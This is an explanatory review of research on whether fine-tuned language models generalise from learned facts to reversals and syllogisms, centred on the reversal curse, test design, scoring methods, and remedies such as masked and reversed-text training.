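# Testing whether fine-tuned language models generalise from learned facts to reversals and syllogisms

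## What the tests ask: facts, reversals, syllogisms and held-out questions

Latent generalisation is a language model's ability to use what it learned in training to answer questions whose answers the training texts imply but never state. Researchers test for it by training a model on invented facts, then asking for one of the facts in reverse or for a conclusion that follows from two of them together. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, take the word "latent" from psychology, where latent learning means learning something that has no use in the current task but may be useful later.

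The best-known failure is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed the film, the models could not name her, though a person who remembered the sentence could do so easily. How much we can learn about a model from this failure depends a good deal on how the test was designed.

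### What training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it uses to compute these probabilities are its weights, and most current models have billions of them. Pretraining sets the weights by going through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusting them to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues this process on a much smaller set of texts that somebody has chosen.

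Take the sentence "gruds are a type of abmes". Fine-tuning on it pushes up this sum, where the bar means "given the text so far":

$$\log P(\text{gruds}) + \log P(\text{are a type of} \mid \text{gruds}) + \log P(\text{abmes} \mid \text{gruds are a type of})$$

The last term represents the fact. No term is the probability of "gruds" given "abmes", because "gruds" comes first and the model has to predict it without context. Training can therefore maximise the sum without giving the model any practice at predicting "gruds" from "abmes".

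A fact in the prompt does not change the model's weights, and the model can use it only while it remains in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, infers "B is A" without difficulty when "A is B" is in its prompt. Failure to understand the word "is" therefore cannot explain why models fail to make this reversal after fine-tuning. For this reason, later tests often include an in-context baseline, which is the score of a model that is given the training texts in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them.

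### A fact and its reversal

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, write a fact as a source, a relation and a target. Here the fact is (gruds, are a type of, abmes), or (A, r, B) for short. The labels don't depend on word order, so gruds are still the source in a sentence that mentions them last.

A reversal gives B and asks for A. Writing one takes the inverse relation, which Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, define in the standard way:

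$$R^{-1}xy \iff Ryx$$

The reversal of a fact (A, r, B) is (B, r⁻¹, A), where r⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation r. For example, if a wheel is part of a car, then the car has the wheel as a part. Some relations, such as marriage and identity, are their own inverse. Berglund and colleagues use identity. They intend each description to fit exactly one person, so the name and the description can swap places around the word "is".

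Most relations need new words when reversed, and category facts are easy to reverse incorrectly. "Gruds are a type of abmes" reverses to "abmes include gruds". But if the same fact is written as "all gruds are abmes", swapping the nouns gives "all abmes are gruds", which does not follow, just as "all dogs are mammals" does not imply "all mammals are dogs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*, Aristotle allowed the terms to be swapped in "no A are B" and "some A are B", while "all A are B" yields only "some B are A", which assumes that there are some As. A test that counted "all abmes are gruds" as the correct reversal would penalise models that correctly rejected it.

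Rewording can also add information that the original didn't contain. "B's mother is A" implies that A has a child B, but the question "Who is A's son?" adds that B is male. An inverse may also have several right answers where the original had one. If abmes include forty kinds of creature, a marker who accepts only "gruds" will mark the other thirty-nine correct answers wrong. Chaudhry and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for every valid answer and scoring the whole list.

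### Questions that join two facts

In a category syllogism, one fact is that a class belongs to a larger class, another is that the larger class has a property, and the conclusion is that the smaller class has that property too. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. The middle term, abmes, links the two facts but does not appear in the conclusion.

The other kind of two-step question follows a chain of relations. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ask, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Their training data contain (Russ, is married to, Hay) and (Hay, was born in, Showing), where Showing is an invented city and Hay is the bridge between the two facts.

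A chain question includes a phrase, such as "Russ's spouse", that identifies the first fact to retrieve, whereas the category question "What are gruds like?" contains nothing that points to abmes. However, category facts share classes and repeat properties, so a model may reach "rony" by loose association. This is less likely in a well-made chain, where only Hay connects Russ with Showing.

Either task changes if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally. If it first writes that she was born in 1989, it then only has to recall who won that year.

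Reversals, syllogisms and chains all test entailment, where the answer must be true if the learned facts are true. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) distinguish entailment from paraphrase, which restates a fact in other words, and from statistical generalisation. They illustrate statistical generalisation with a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes her books in French. She is very probably, but not necessarily, a native speaker.

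### A test in five lines

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built a large invented taxonomy out of nonsense words, including gruds, abmes and rony. A toy version in the same spirit needs only five training lines:

1. Gruds are a type of abmes.
2. Abmes are rony.
3. Telk are a type of vorps.
4. Vorps are zept.
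5. Mibs include femp.

A real experiment would present each line in many wordings; Berglund and colleagues used thirty per fact. After fine-tuning, the model has to complete the questions.

| Question | Purpose | Right answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruds belong to the class of … | recall of line 1 | abmes | vorps |
| A quality that all abmes have is being … | recall of line 2 | rony | zept |
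| Abmes include … | reversal of line 1 | gruds | telk |
| Gruds are … | syllogism from lines 1 and 2 | rony | zept |

The last two are held-out questions, whose answers the five lines imply but don't state. The experimenter holds out the particular answer, but the general pattern may well be in the training set. In one dataset of Coda-Forno and colleagues, 1,000 entities and 20 relations give 40,000 sequences, counting both directions. They trained on 39,800 and held out the reversals of 200 facts, so the model had ample evidence that such relations can be reversed. Line 5 gives a little evidence of the same kind here by showing the "include" wording once.

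The distractors, "telk" and "zept", are both true of something else in the training lines (vorps include telk, and vorps are zept), and each appears as often as the correct answer it is paired with and in the same position. Lampinen and colleagues choose their distractors on this principle, so that a model cannot identify the answer from the nearby words. If the distractor were a word from outside the training set, a model could pick "rony" merely because it had seen that word in fine-tuning. The syllogism in the toy test still has a weakness, because a model can get from gruds to abmes to rony by association as well as by logic. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that something similar explains part of their fine-tuned models' success on simple syllogisms. If "some" replaces "all" in the premises, the same association usually leads to an invalid conclusion, so a serious test includes such cases.

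The tests start with recall because a model can't reverse or combine facts it never learned. Suppose a model recalls line 1 seven times in ten and line 2 seven times in ten, independently. It then has both premises available only 49% of the time, so a syllogism score of 49% could mean that it combines them perfectly whenever it recalls both. Balesni and colleagues could interpret their models' failures as failures to combine facts because those models answered the single-fact questions almost perfectly. The recall questions should use fresh wording, to rule out simple repetition of a memorised string, but they must keep the learned direction. A model that fails recall but passes the reversal is also a warning sign, because it probably got the answer some other way.

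### Marking the answers

In free generation, the model writes an answer and the marker checks whether it exactly matches the expected one. Berglund and colleagues do this at temperature zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. Chaudhry and colleagues sample at temperature 1, where the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so less probable ones sometimes appear.

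Likelihood scoring requires no writing. The experimenter attaches each candidate answer to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), candidate $a_i$ after question $x$ scores

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where $a_i^j$ is the candidate's j-th token and $a_i^{<j}$ the tokens before it. The highest score wins. Lampinen and colleagues mark this way and keep the candidates out of the prompt. For a reversal that is essential. With "gruds" and "telk" printed in the question as options, a model could work forwards from gruds to abmes, the direction it has learned, and never reverse anything.

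Every extra token lowers an answer's summed log-probability, so raw scores favour short answers. Suppose "rony" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, and "zept" into three with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.10 and 0.08, so "rony" wins. If the log-probabilities are averaged per token, "zept" wins, by −0.84 to −1.15. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists the usual corrections: divide by length in tokens or in bytes, or subtract the candidate's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of words that are probable whatever the question is. Any of these can change which answer wins, as averaging per token does here, so researchers should choose one when they design the test, before they analyse the results.

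Exact match and likelihood comparison can give very different results. After "gruds are", a fine-tuned model may well write "a type of abmes", which is true and learned from training but scores zero under exact match. Comparing the likelihoods of "rony" and "zept" avoids this problem. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports 71.6% for a small English model by raw likelihood and 33.1% when the model had to write the answer. Part of the reason, as *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) explains, is that likelihood scoring supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, while a model that writes freely has to continue from its own choices. Ranking the right answer first in a short list is easier than writing it out, so failing to rank it first is stronger evidence against generalisation. Berglund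 and colleagues reported both kinds of failure.

Neither method directly measures what a model has inferred. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that models are trained to predict what people would write, so a model might in principle have inferred "B is A" and still not produce it.

Chance level is the expected score from random guessing. With k candidates it is 1/k, so it is one half for each question in the toy test. A guesser would get both the reversal and the syllogism right one time in four, so real tests need far more facts. Lampinen and colleagues use six candidate statements for each simple syllogism ("all", "some" or "no", in either direction), so the chance level is one in six. They count only the strongest conclusion as correct, such as "all troff are yomp", although "some yomp are troff" also follows if there are any troff.

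Free generation gives the model no list of answers to choose from, so chance is close to zero. Balesni and colleagues estimated chance performance from the data by comparing the probability their model assigned to the right answers with the probability it assigned to answers shuffled in from other questions. Scores can also fall below chance. When Lampinen and colleagues had a fine-tuned model choose among four celebrity names, where guessing gives 25%, it scored near zero because it always chose names that had appeared as prediction targets during training. Using "vorps include telk" as line 5 of the toy test would have created the same bias.

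### Why the facts are invented

If a model answers that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, it may have reversed a fact about Cruise's mother, or its pretraining text may have stated the fact in that order. Berglund and colleagues asked about real celebrities and their parents, but they call their conclusions tentative because they did not know what was in the training data. Questions that chain two facts about real people have the same problem, since a web page may state the answer directly.

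A model cannot have learned an invented fact in pretraining, so accuracy above chance has to come from the fine-tuning lines. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by giving their tests to the model before fine-tuning. It scored near chance, which also showed that the distractors did not give the answers away. An answer can still leak in during fine-tuning, for instance when a program that writes extra training text happens to include the reversal.

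Nonsense words can also make a test harder. Lampinen and colleagues used words of four or five letters with plausible English sounds, so that the model would not have to handle strange strings of tokens. When they replaced the celebrities' names in Berglund and colleagues' dataset with nonsense, scores dropped markedly even with all the facts in the prompt. Some apparent reasoning failures may therefore come from difficulty with the vocabulary. Using a fictional person with an ordinary name and an unlikely career avoids most of that difficulty, and the answer still cannot come from pretraining.

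## 2020 to 2023: The first reversal tests and the fictional celebrities

In an early test on invented facts, a model scored high on reversals. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT, a small Google model, from random weights instead of fine-tuning it. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict randomly hidden words from the words on both sides.

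Every fact was a string of three artificial symbols, for a source, a relation and a target. Each logical rule had its own training set. In the symmetry set, half of the relations were symmetric, like marriage, so each fact (e, r, f) came with its reverse (f, r, e). The inversion set paired relations, as in "John loves soccer" and "soccer thrills John". The composition set joined two facts through a middle term. For example, if leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, then leopards are faster than snails. BERT was trained on all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, then tested on the other 10%.

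It got 98.4% of the held-out symmetric facts right and 87.2% of the inverse ones. On composition it got 0.01%.

The first two figures overstate BERT's success, because a model that reverses everything would also score perfectly on a test containing only valid reversals. The other half of the relations in the symmetry set appeared only in random facts, which gave no sign that they were symmetric, and BERT reversed those nearly every time too. Kassner and colleagues thought this test was unfair because BERT had never seen evidence that a relation could be one-way. So they added relations in which the same entity often appeared in both first and last place but no fact was ever paired with its reverse. BERT memorised these facts, but it still treated the relation as symmetric about 85% of the time on held-out ones. Adding similar counterexamples to the inversion set cut the score there from 87%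 to 17%.

A model that mostly ignored the order of the entities would behave like this, and masked training makes that easy to learn. Masking the source trains the model to predict it from the target, so one sentence can provide training in both directions. This fits a much later finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that reversals succeed only if training includes predicting the source.

Longer training did not make composition work, but precision rose to a peak of 76% when Kassner and colleagues made the facts more regular. They sorted the entities into groups of ten, let relations hold between whole groups (every plane is faster than every car), and stated which entities shared a group. Some of the correct conclusions may not have come from two-step inference. Two groups of ten yield a hundred conclusions, and about ninety of them were in the training set, so a model that knew which things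 were planes could have copied a missing conclusion from those about other planes, without using the intermediate facts about cars.

Kassner and colleagues also tried BERT and its relative RoBERTa with ordinary pretraining, and reported results for whichever was more consistent. On capitals, the answers in the two directions agreed 59 times out of 60. On comparisons of which of two countries is larger, the answers contradicted each other 99 times out of 153. For example, the model's answers made Brazil smaller than Russia and Russia smaller than Brazil. But a Google search found "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" 54,800 times and "indonesia's capital is jakarta" 1,290 times, so the model may have done well on capitals because it had memorised both sentences. They gave this as their reason for inventing facts.

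### The fictional celebrities

GPT-3 and Llama-1, the main models in the September 2023 experiments of Berglund and colleagues, predict from left to right only. GPT-4 wrote the material, which consisted of pairs of an invented name and a description. Berglund and colleagues dealt these pairs at random into three subsets of thirty facts:

- In the name-first subset the name always precedes the description, as with Daphne Barrington and her film.
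- In the description-first subset it always follows, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
- In the third subset every fact appears in both orders, in separate documents.

GPT-4 produced thirty rewordings of each fact by filling in templates, and each rewording kept the order of the original. That made 900 documents for each one-way subset and 1,800 for the two-way one. No document mentioned more than one celebrity. The two-way facts were included to help the model by showing it that facts in this collection tend to appear in both orders, and they were never used as test questions.

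Berglund and colleagues tested each one-way fact with ten new prompts in each direction. A description-to-name prompt might be a plain question or an unfinished sentence such as "Known for being the director of …". They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, three times each. They had first tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest, and they ran a similar search on Meta's Llama-7b. They also repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-3 with a hundred facts per subset and a hundred rewordings of each, 40,000 documents in all.

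| Model and data | Order in training | Same order at test | Reversed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, 30 facts per subset | name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 175B, 30 facts per subset | description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3 350M, 100 facts per subset | name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 350M, 100 facts per subset | description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

These scores count only exact matches, so a correct description in different words gets no credit. A model that calls Barrington a film-maker instead of a director is marked wrong, which partly explains why the name-first facts score only 50% even in the trained order. The 0.1% in the second row is weak evidence because the answer there is also a description. The zero in the first row is much stronger evidence because the answer is a name, and the second row shows that the same model can produce names almost perfectly after a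 description when it was trained on them in that order.

A model that scores zero on exact match could still give the correct name a slightly higher probability than a wrong one. To test this, Berglund and colleagues took each name-first fact and averaged the log-probability of the correct name over ten description-to-name prompts, then did the same for a random wrong name from the fine-tuning data. In the first run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the wrong ones. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference.

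With thirty facts per run, the tests could have missed a small preference for the correct name. But the averages show little sign of one, since the wrong names scored slightly higher in eleven of the twelve runs. The runs share their facts, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from independent runs would be. If some of the wrong names came from the description-first subset, that could explain their lead, because fine-tuning had trained the model to produce those names after descriptions.

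Another experiment tested instructions instead of facts. One dataset put the question first (answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web"), and the other put the answer first (answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?"). Each had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so the model could learn to follow such instructions. On the remaining 100, Llama-1 models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attributed the few correct answers in the second case to chance, because an answer memorised for one question sometimes suits another.

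Berglund and colleagues also posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong, a discussion forum, as *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. One reader pointed out that "the apple is red" does not give "red is the apple", so a model that declines to reverse "is" may not be making a logical error. Berglund and colleagues asked whether this objection applied to their experiment with fictional celebrities. After reading the description of the experiment, the reader maintained that it did, but agreed that a good enough model should manage these particular reversals. The reader thought it would do so by knowing a lot about composers and chancellors rather than by applying a general rule about "is". BERT's results support this point, since its general rule led it to reverse almost everything. Another reader argued that grammar alone often does not show whether a sentence with "is" can be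 reversed, so a model may be right not to try. Berglund and colleagues replied that, if this were the explanation, training should still have made the name more probable after the description, and it had not done so at all.

A third reader blamed fine-tuning, arguing that pretraining has already taught a model that Daphne Barrington is not anyone notable, and that a few thousand sentences have to overcome this. If so, weaker models should do better because they have less to unlearn, and facts learned in pretraining should be easier to reverse. The first prediction fails on the paper's own results, since the smallest GPT-3 model did no better than the largest. Two other groups had evidence on the second.

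### Facts learned in pretraining

In August 2023, a month before the reversal curse had its name, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, noticed the same asymmetry in models at Anthropic. An influence function estimates how much more probable a given completion would become if a certain text z had more weight in training:

$$\text{influence}(z) = \nabla_\theta \log P(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})^{\top} \,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log P(z)$$

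Here θ stands for the model's weights. The first factor is the direction that would make the completion more probable, and the last is the direction in which training on z moves the weights. If the two directions agree, z has a high influence. The matrix G describes how sharply the model's predictions change as the weights move, and λI is a small correction that keeps the inverse stable.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". Those texts consistently had the office before the name. To test this pattern, they made up a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured the influence of many variants of it. Rewordings remained highly influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence dropped, and deleting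 the office altogether did not change it further, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from its link to Astrobia.

The same thing happened with translation. In a model with 52 billion weights, the texts that most helped it translate English into Mandarin had the English first, and putting the Mandarin first cut their influence, typically by a factor of ten or more.

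This evidence is indirect because an influence function is a local estimate, valid for small changes around the finished weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalise across word order over a full training run in ways the estimate cannot capture. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the measurements on those models.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) published *Physics of Language Models* a few days after the paper by Berglund and colleagues appeared. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained left-to-right models on them from scratch. Every biography began with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They then asked the models for the name, given the rest of the biography.

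They trained the models on such questions for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The setup resembles the two-way subset of fictional celebrities but provides far more data, with examples from 50,000 people instead of thirty facts. The ten kinds of question ranged from giving only a birth date, which can fit several people, to giving all six attributes and asking only for the first name. Accuracy was near zero on all ten. It remained near zero when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the beginning of each sentence, and when the questions were mixed in with the biographies from the start of training. Using fifty times as many people and a model more than five times the size did not change the result.

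Allen-Zhu and Li's models had learned the facts about these people. When trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they correctly answered over 96% of ordinary questions, such as where Anya was born. Scores on inverse search rose when the name appeared in a later sentence, after some of the attributes, but Allen-Zhu and Li say that the task is then no longer a reversal.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and blame left-to-right training. Their experiments support the narrower claim that these models cannot answer questions in one order after left-to-right training on facts stated only in the other. The models were also small and had seen only biographies and questions about them, whereas a model with ordinary pretraining has seen countless facts stated both ways. The two studies complement each other fairly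 well. Berglund and colleagues used large pretrained models and little new data, Allen-Zhu and Li used small models trained from scratch on a lot of data, and both found accuracy close to zero on reversed questions.

### Did the training format cause it?

In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (November 2023), the writer Andrew Mayne disputed the result and criticised how Berglund and colleagues had formatted their data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service took each example as a prompt and a completion. The name-first facts had the name in the prompt and the description in the completion. If the service trains only on the completion, the model practises producing the description after the name but never practises producing the name.

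Mayne left the prompt empty, put whole sentences into the completion, and reported better results. The main example was a book that Tom Cruise never wrote. After fine-tuning on sentences that linked Cruise to the book, gpt-3.5-turbo could name Cruise when given the book.

Berglund and colleagues replied in the LessWrong thread that they had trained on the prompt as well. The paper's appendix says this about the search over settings on the smallest GPT-3 and the run with 40,000 documents, but they conceded that they should have made it more prominent. The format Mayne recommended was therefore close to the one they had used.

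Even if Berglund and colleagues had trained on completions alone, the format could explain only a little. Training on the whole sentence only adds practice at writing the name with nothing before it. That can make "Tom Cruise" a more likely answer to questions in general, but it does not link the name to the book. Berglund and colleagues made this point in their second reply, noting that Mayne had trained on a single name, so the model might just have been giving "Tom Cruise" as an answer more often. Asking the same model about a different invented book would have shown whether it was.

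They had run this kind of check themselves on Llama-7b, with thirty wordings of the Daphne Barrington fact. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns artificial input vectors to put before the text. They then measured how well the model predicted her name after her own description and after descriptions of other people. It did about equally well on both, so it had not learned to link the description to the name.

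One reader noted that Mayne's method worked for Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne, which again suggests that it depended on the name being famous. The same reader's better objection was that nobody outside OpenAI can check what its fine-tuning service does with a prompt, or whether it will do the same next month. This weakens the GPT-3 results, but not the results from the Llama-7b models, which Berglund and colleagues trained themselves and which also failed to reverse. It also doesn't affect Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because their biographies were running text with no prompt to leave out.

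### Real celebrities and their parents

The best-known example of the reversal curse comes from the weakest experiment in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 each parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases, according to the paper's main text. A figure caption in the paper and a separate note on it both give 28%.

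The 79% and 33% usually quoted together are percentages of different sets. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The reverse question was also marked more leniently. Because a parent may have several children, GPT-4 got ten attempts and had to name the right child only once.

The gap is therefore large, but the direction of the question may not be the cause, because reversing the question also swaps a famous name for an obscure one. Tom Cruise appears in an enormous number of texts and Mary Lee Pfeiffer in very few. Berglund and colleagues suspect that texts rarely put the parent first, and that GPT-4 therefore mostly learned these facts in one order. But a model might equally have learned too little about Pfeiffer to use her name, in which case it would fail even if it stored every fact in both directions. One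 reader in the thread added that a name like hers is ambiguous. "Tom Cruise" can safely be taken to mean the famous one, but finding the right Mary Lee Pfeiffer requires going through all the women of that name and noticing that one has a famous son.

Fame might also have the opposite effect. Another reader expected people to find "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" the easier question, since many who would recognise her name could not recall it unprompted. A common name should also be easier for a model to produce than a rare one. With real people, it is hard to tell how much each effect matters. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because every name in the two one-way subsets appears equally often.

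Refusals are the other difficulty. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private people, and Pfeiffer, unlike her son, is a private person. The prompt may have made refusals more likely, because it instructed the model to answer "I don't know" when the answer was unknown and gave a question about Kathy Pratt's mother as an example. Berglund and colleagues raised the issue of privacy training and repeated the test on Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Privacy training therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the Llama models' training data had the same imbalance between famous and obscure names, so the comparison doesn't control for fame.

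Cruise's mother goes by more than one name, and Berglund and colleagues later agreed that they should have chosen a different headline example. In the note on the post, they say that GPT-4 can sometimes name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son when given a different prompt, and that they expect it to fail more reliably on less famous actors whose surname differs from their parent's, such as Gabriel Macht. One reader found a prompt that usually worked. It told GPT-4 that if it didn't know the answer, it should list some celebrities and their mothers' names and look for Pfeiffer among them. That search goes from child to mother, the direction that GPT-4 could already manage.

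## 2023 to 2024: Explanations and remedies, and what they did to the test

In 2024 two groups explained why models given ordinary training can recall a fact in only one direction. Other researchers were already finding ways to train models in both directions. These remedies raised scores on reversed questions from zero to 70% or more, but also made the scores harder to interpret.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

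Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied models simple enough to analyse exactly. The simplest reads one token and predicts the next. In its plainest version the weights form a table Θ, with a row for each token the model might read and a column for each token that might follow:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\Theta_{ik}}}$$

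Only row i appears in the formula. Suppose the vocabulary is gruds, abmes, telk and vorps, and all sixteen entries start at zero, so every word has a predicted probability of 25%. Training on "gruds abmes" raises the abmes entry in the gruds row and lowers the other three. Once the abmes entry reaches 3 and the others reach −1, abmes has a probability of 95% after gruds. The abmes row still contains only zeros because training included no predictions after abmes, so the probability of gruds after abmes is still 25%.

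Adding a second fact in both orders, "telk vorps" and "vorps telk", changes the telk and vorps rows and again leaves the abmes row unchanged. However many such examples we add, this model cannot learn reversal as a general rule. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind current language models. As training continues, the probability of the correct answer approaches certainty in the trained direction but never rises above chance for the held-out reversal, even though the training data includes other pairs in both orders. They also showed that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately remains at chance on the direct step from A to C.

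The proofs assume that different tokens share almost nothing. In a real model, all words pass through the same weights, so training on one fact could help with the reverse of another. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a 24-layer model from scratch on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in one. Averaged over ten runs, the model did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing directions. An experiment with 800 tokens can't rule out that shared weights help at a larger scale, but the near-zero scores of Berglund and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest they don't help much.

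Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the same failure without referring to weights. The probability of two words occurring together can be split up in two ways:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

For true probabilities the two products are equal. Next-token training on "A B" fits only the left one, and nothing makes the model's own estimates agree with each other. Suppose the toy model has learned "gruds abmes" and "telk vorps" equally well, each in that order only. It gives abmes a probability of 0.948 after gruds and 0.017 after telk. If gruds and telk are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

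$$P(\text{gruds} \mid \text{abmes}) = \frac{0.948}{0.948 + 0.017} \approx 0.98$$

Yet the model's direct prediction is 25%. The forward weights contain the answer, but extracting it requires checking how strongly each possible source predicts abmes. GPT-4 did roughly this in writing when prompted to list celebrities and their mothers, but a model that answers immediately has no such list to search.

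### Training the model to fill in blanks

If the training objective causes the reversal curse, a different objective should help. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a family of models pretrained by blank infilling. This method hides stretches of text and, like BERT's masking, trains the model to predict earlier text from later text.

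Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM and Llama models on the name-first descriptions of fictional celebrities, then asked for the name given the description. GLM scored 88% with 2 billion weights and 74% with 10 billion, while Llama scored 0% at both sizes they tried. GLM and Llama differ in more than their training objective, so a comparison using only GLM is more informative. When the same two GLM models were fine-tuned on next-token prediction instead, both scored 0% on the reversed questions and about 70% in the trained order.

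They then adapted Llama with a method they named BICO. Llama's attention, the mechanism that uses other tokens when processing each token, normally covers only earlier tokens. BICO extends it to later ones during fine-tuning. Llama was not trained to attend to later tokens, so BICO encodes each one as if it were the same distance earlier. It blanks out 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. Half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction, because without any the models tended to produce rambling text. At test time the model writes from left to right as usual. Accuracy in the reversed order rose from 0% to 68% for the smaller Llama and 72% for the larger, with no loss in the trained order.

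The gains elsewhere were modest. Accuracy on school maths problems rewritten to run backwards rose from 5.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.5% with BICO. On the description-first facts, BICO made the right description more probable after the name, but exact-match scores hardly moved. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because a name, unlike a description, can have many correct continuations.

Kitouni and colleagues saw a weakness in hiding a fixed 15% of tokens. If a name has two tokens, random masking hides both only about 2% of the time (0.15 squared). When it hides only one, the visible token helps the model predict the other. The invented entities in the 2020 BERT experiments were single symbols, so one mask hid the whole entity. Kitouni and colleagues drew a new masking rate between 0 and 100% each time, which amounts to training on every possible order of prediction. On invented pairs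 of two-token keys and values, next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards, 15% masking scored about 21% both ways, and the variable rate scored 100% both ways. A fixed rate can work, as it did for BICO, but BICO started from a pretrained model and kept some next-token training.

The variable rate worked much less well on real text. Kitouni and colleagues built a dataset, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages and asked about pairs of entities in both directions. They trained models of about 100 million weights from scratch. Models trained with the variable rate answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for next-token training. They answered 11% of forward questions correctly, compared with 14% for next-token training. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that the harder objective needs larger models.

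Later work has upheld the main explanation. The 2026 finding that a model must practise predicting the source comes from Coda-Forno and colleagues, who compared masking objectives on four reversal benchmarks. They also found signs that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write by filling in masked tokens and suffer much less from the problem. They point out that learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" does not by itself explain success on "B is ___". For a one-layer model, they prove that both word orders draw on the same stored link between the tokens, so training on one also improves the other. These models do generalise, but by applying a prediction they have already practised, A from B, to a new word order.

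### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction and changed the text. Their method uses every training text twice, once as written and once back to front, so that backward English becomes something like a second language for the model. They tried four ways of reversing:

- token by token
- word by word, so that a sentence ending in "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" starts with "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to"
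- word by word with names kept whole, which gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and needs another program to find the names
- in segments of random length, up to a maximum, with the words inside each segment left in order and a marker between segments

The parts of the text that reversal keeps whole determine what the model can later recall, because at test time it has to write the name from left to right. On pairs of invented symbols, word reversal scored 96% when each entity had two words, 17% with three and 2% with five. Reversal that kept entities whole scored 100% at every length. Reversing the order of random segments worked as well once the segments could be as long as an entity.

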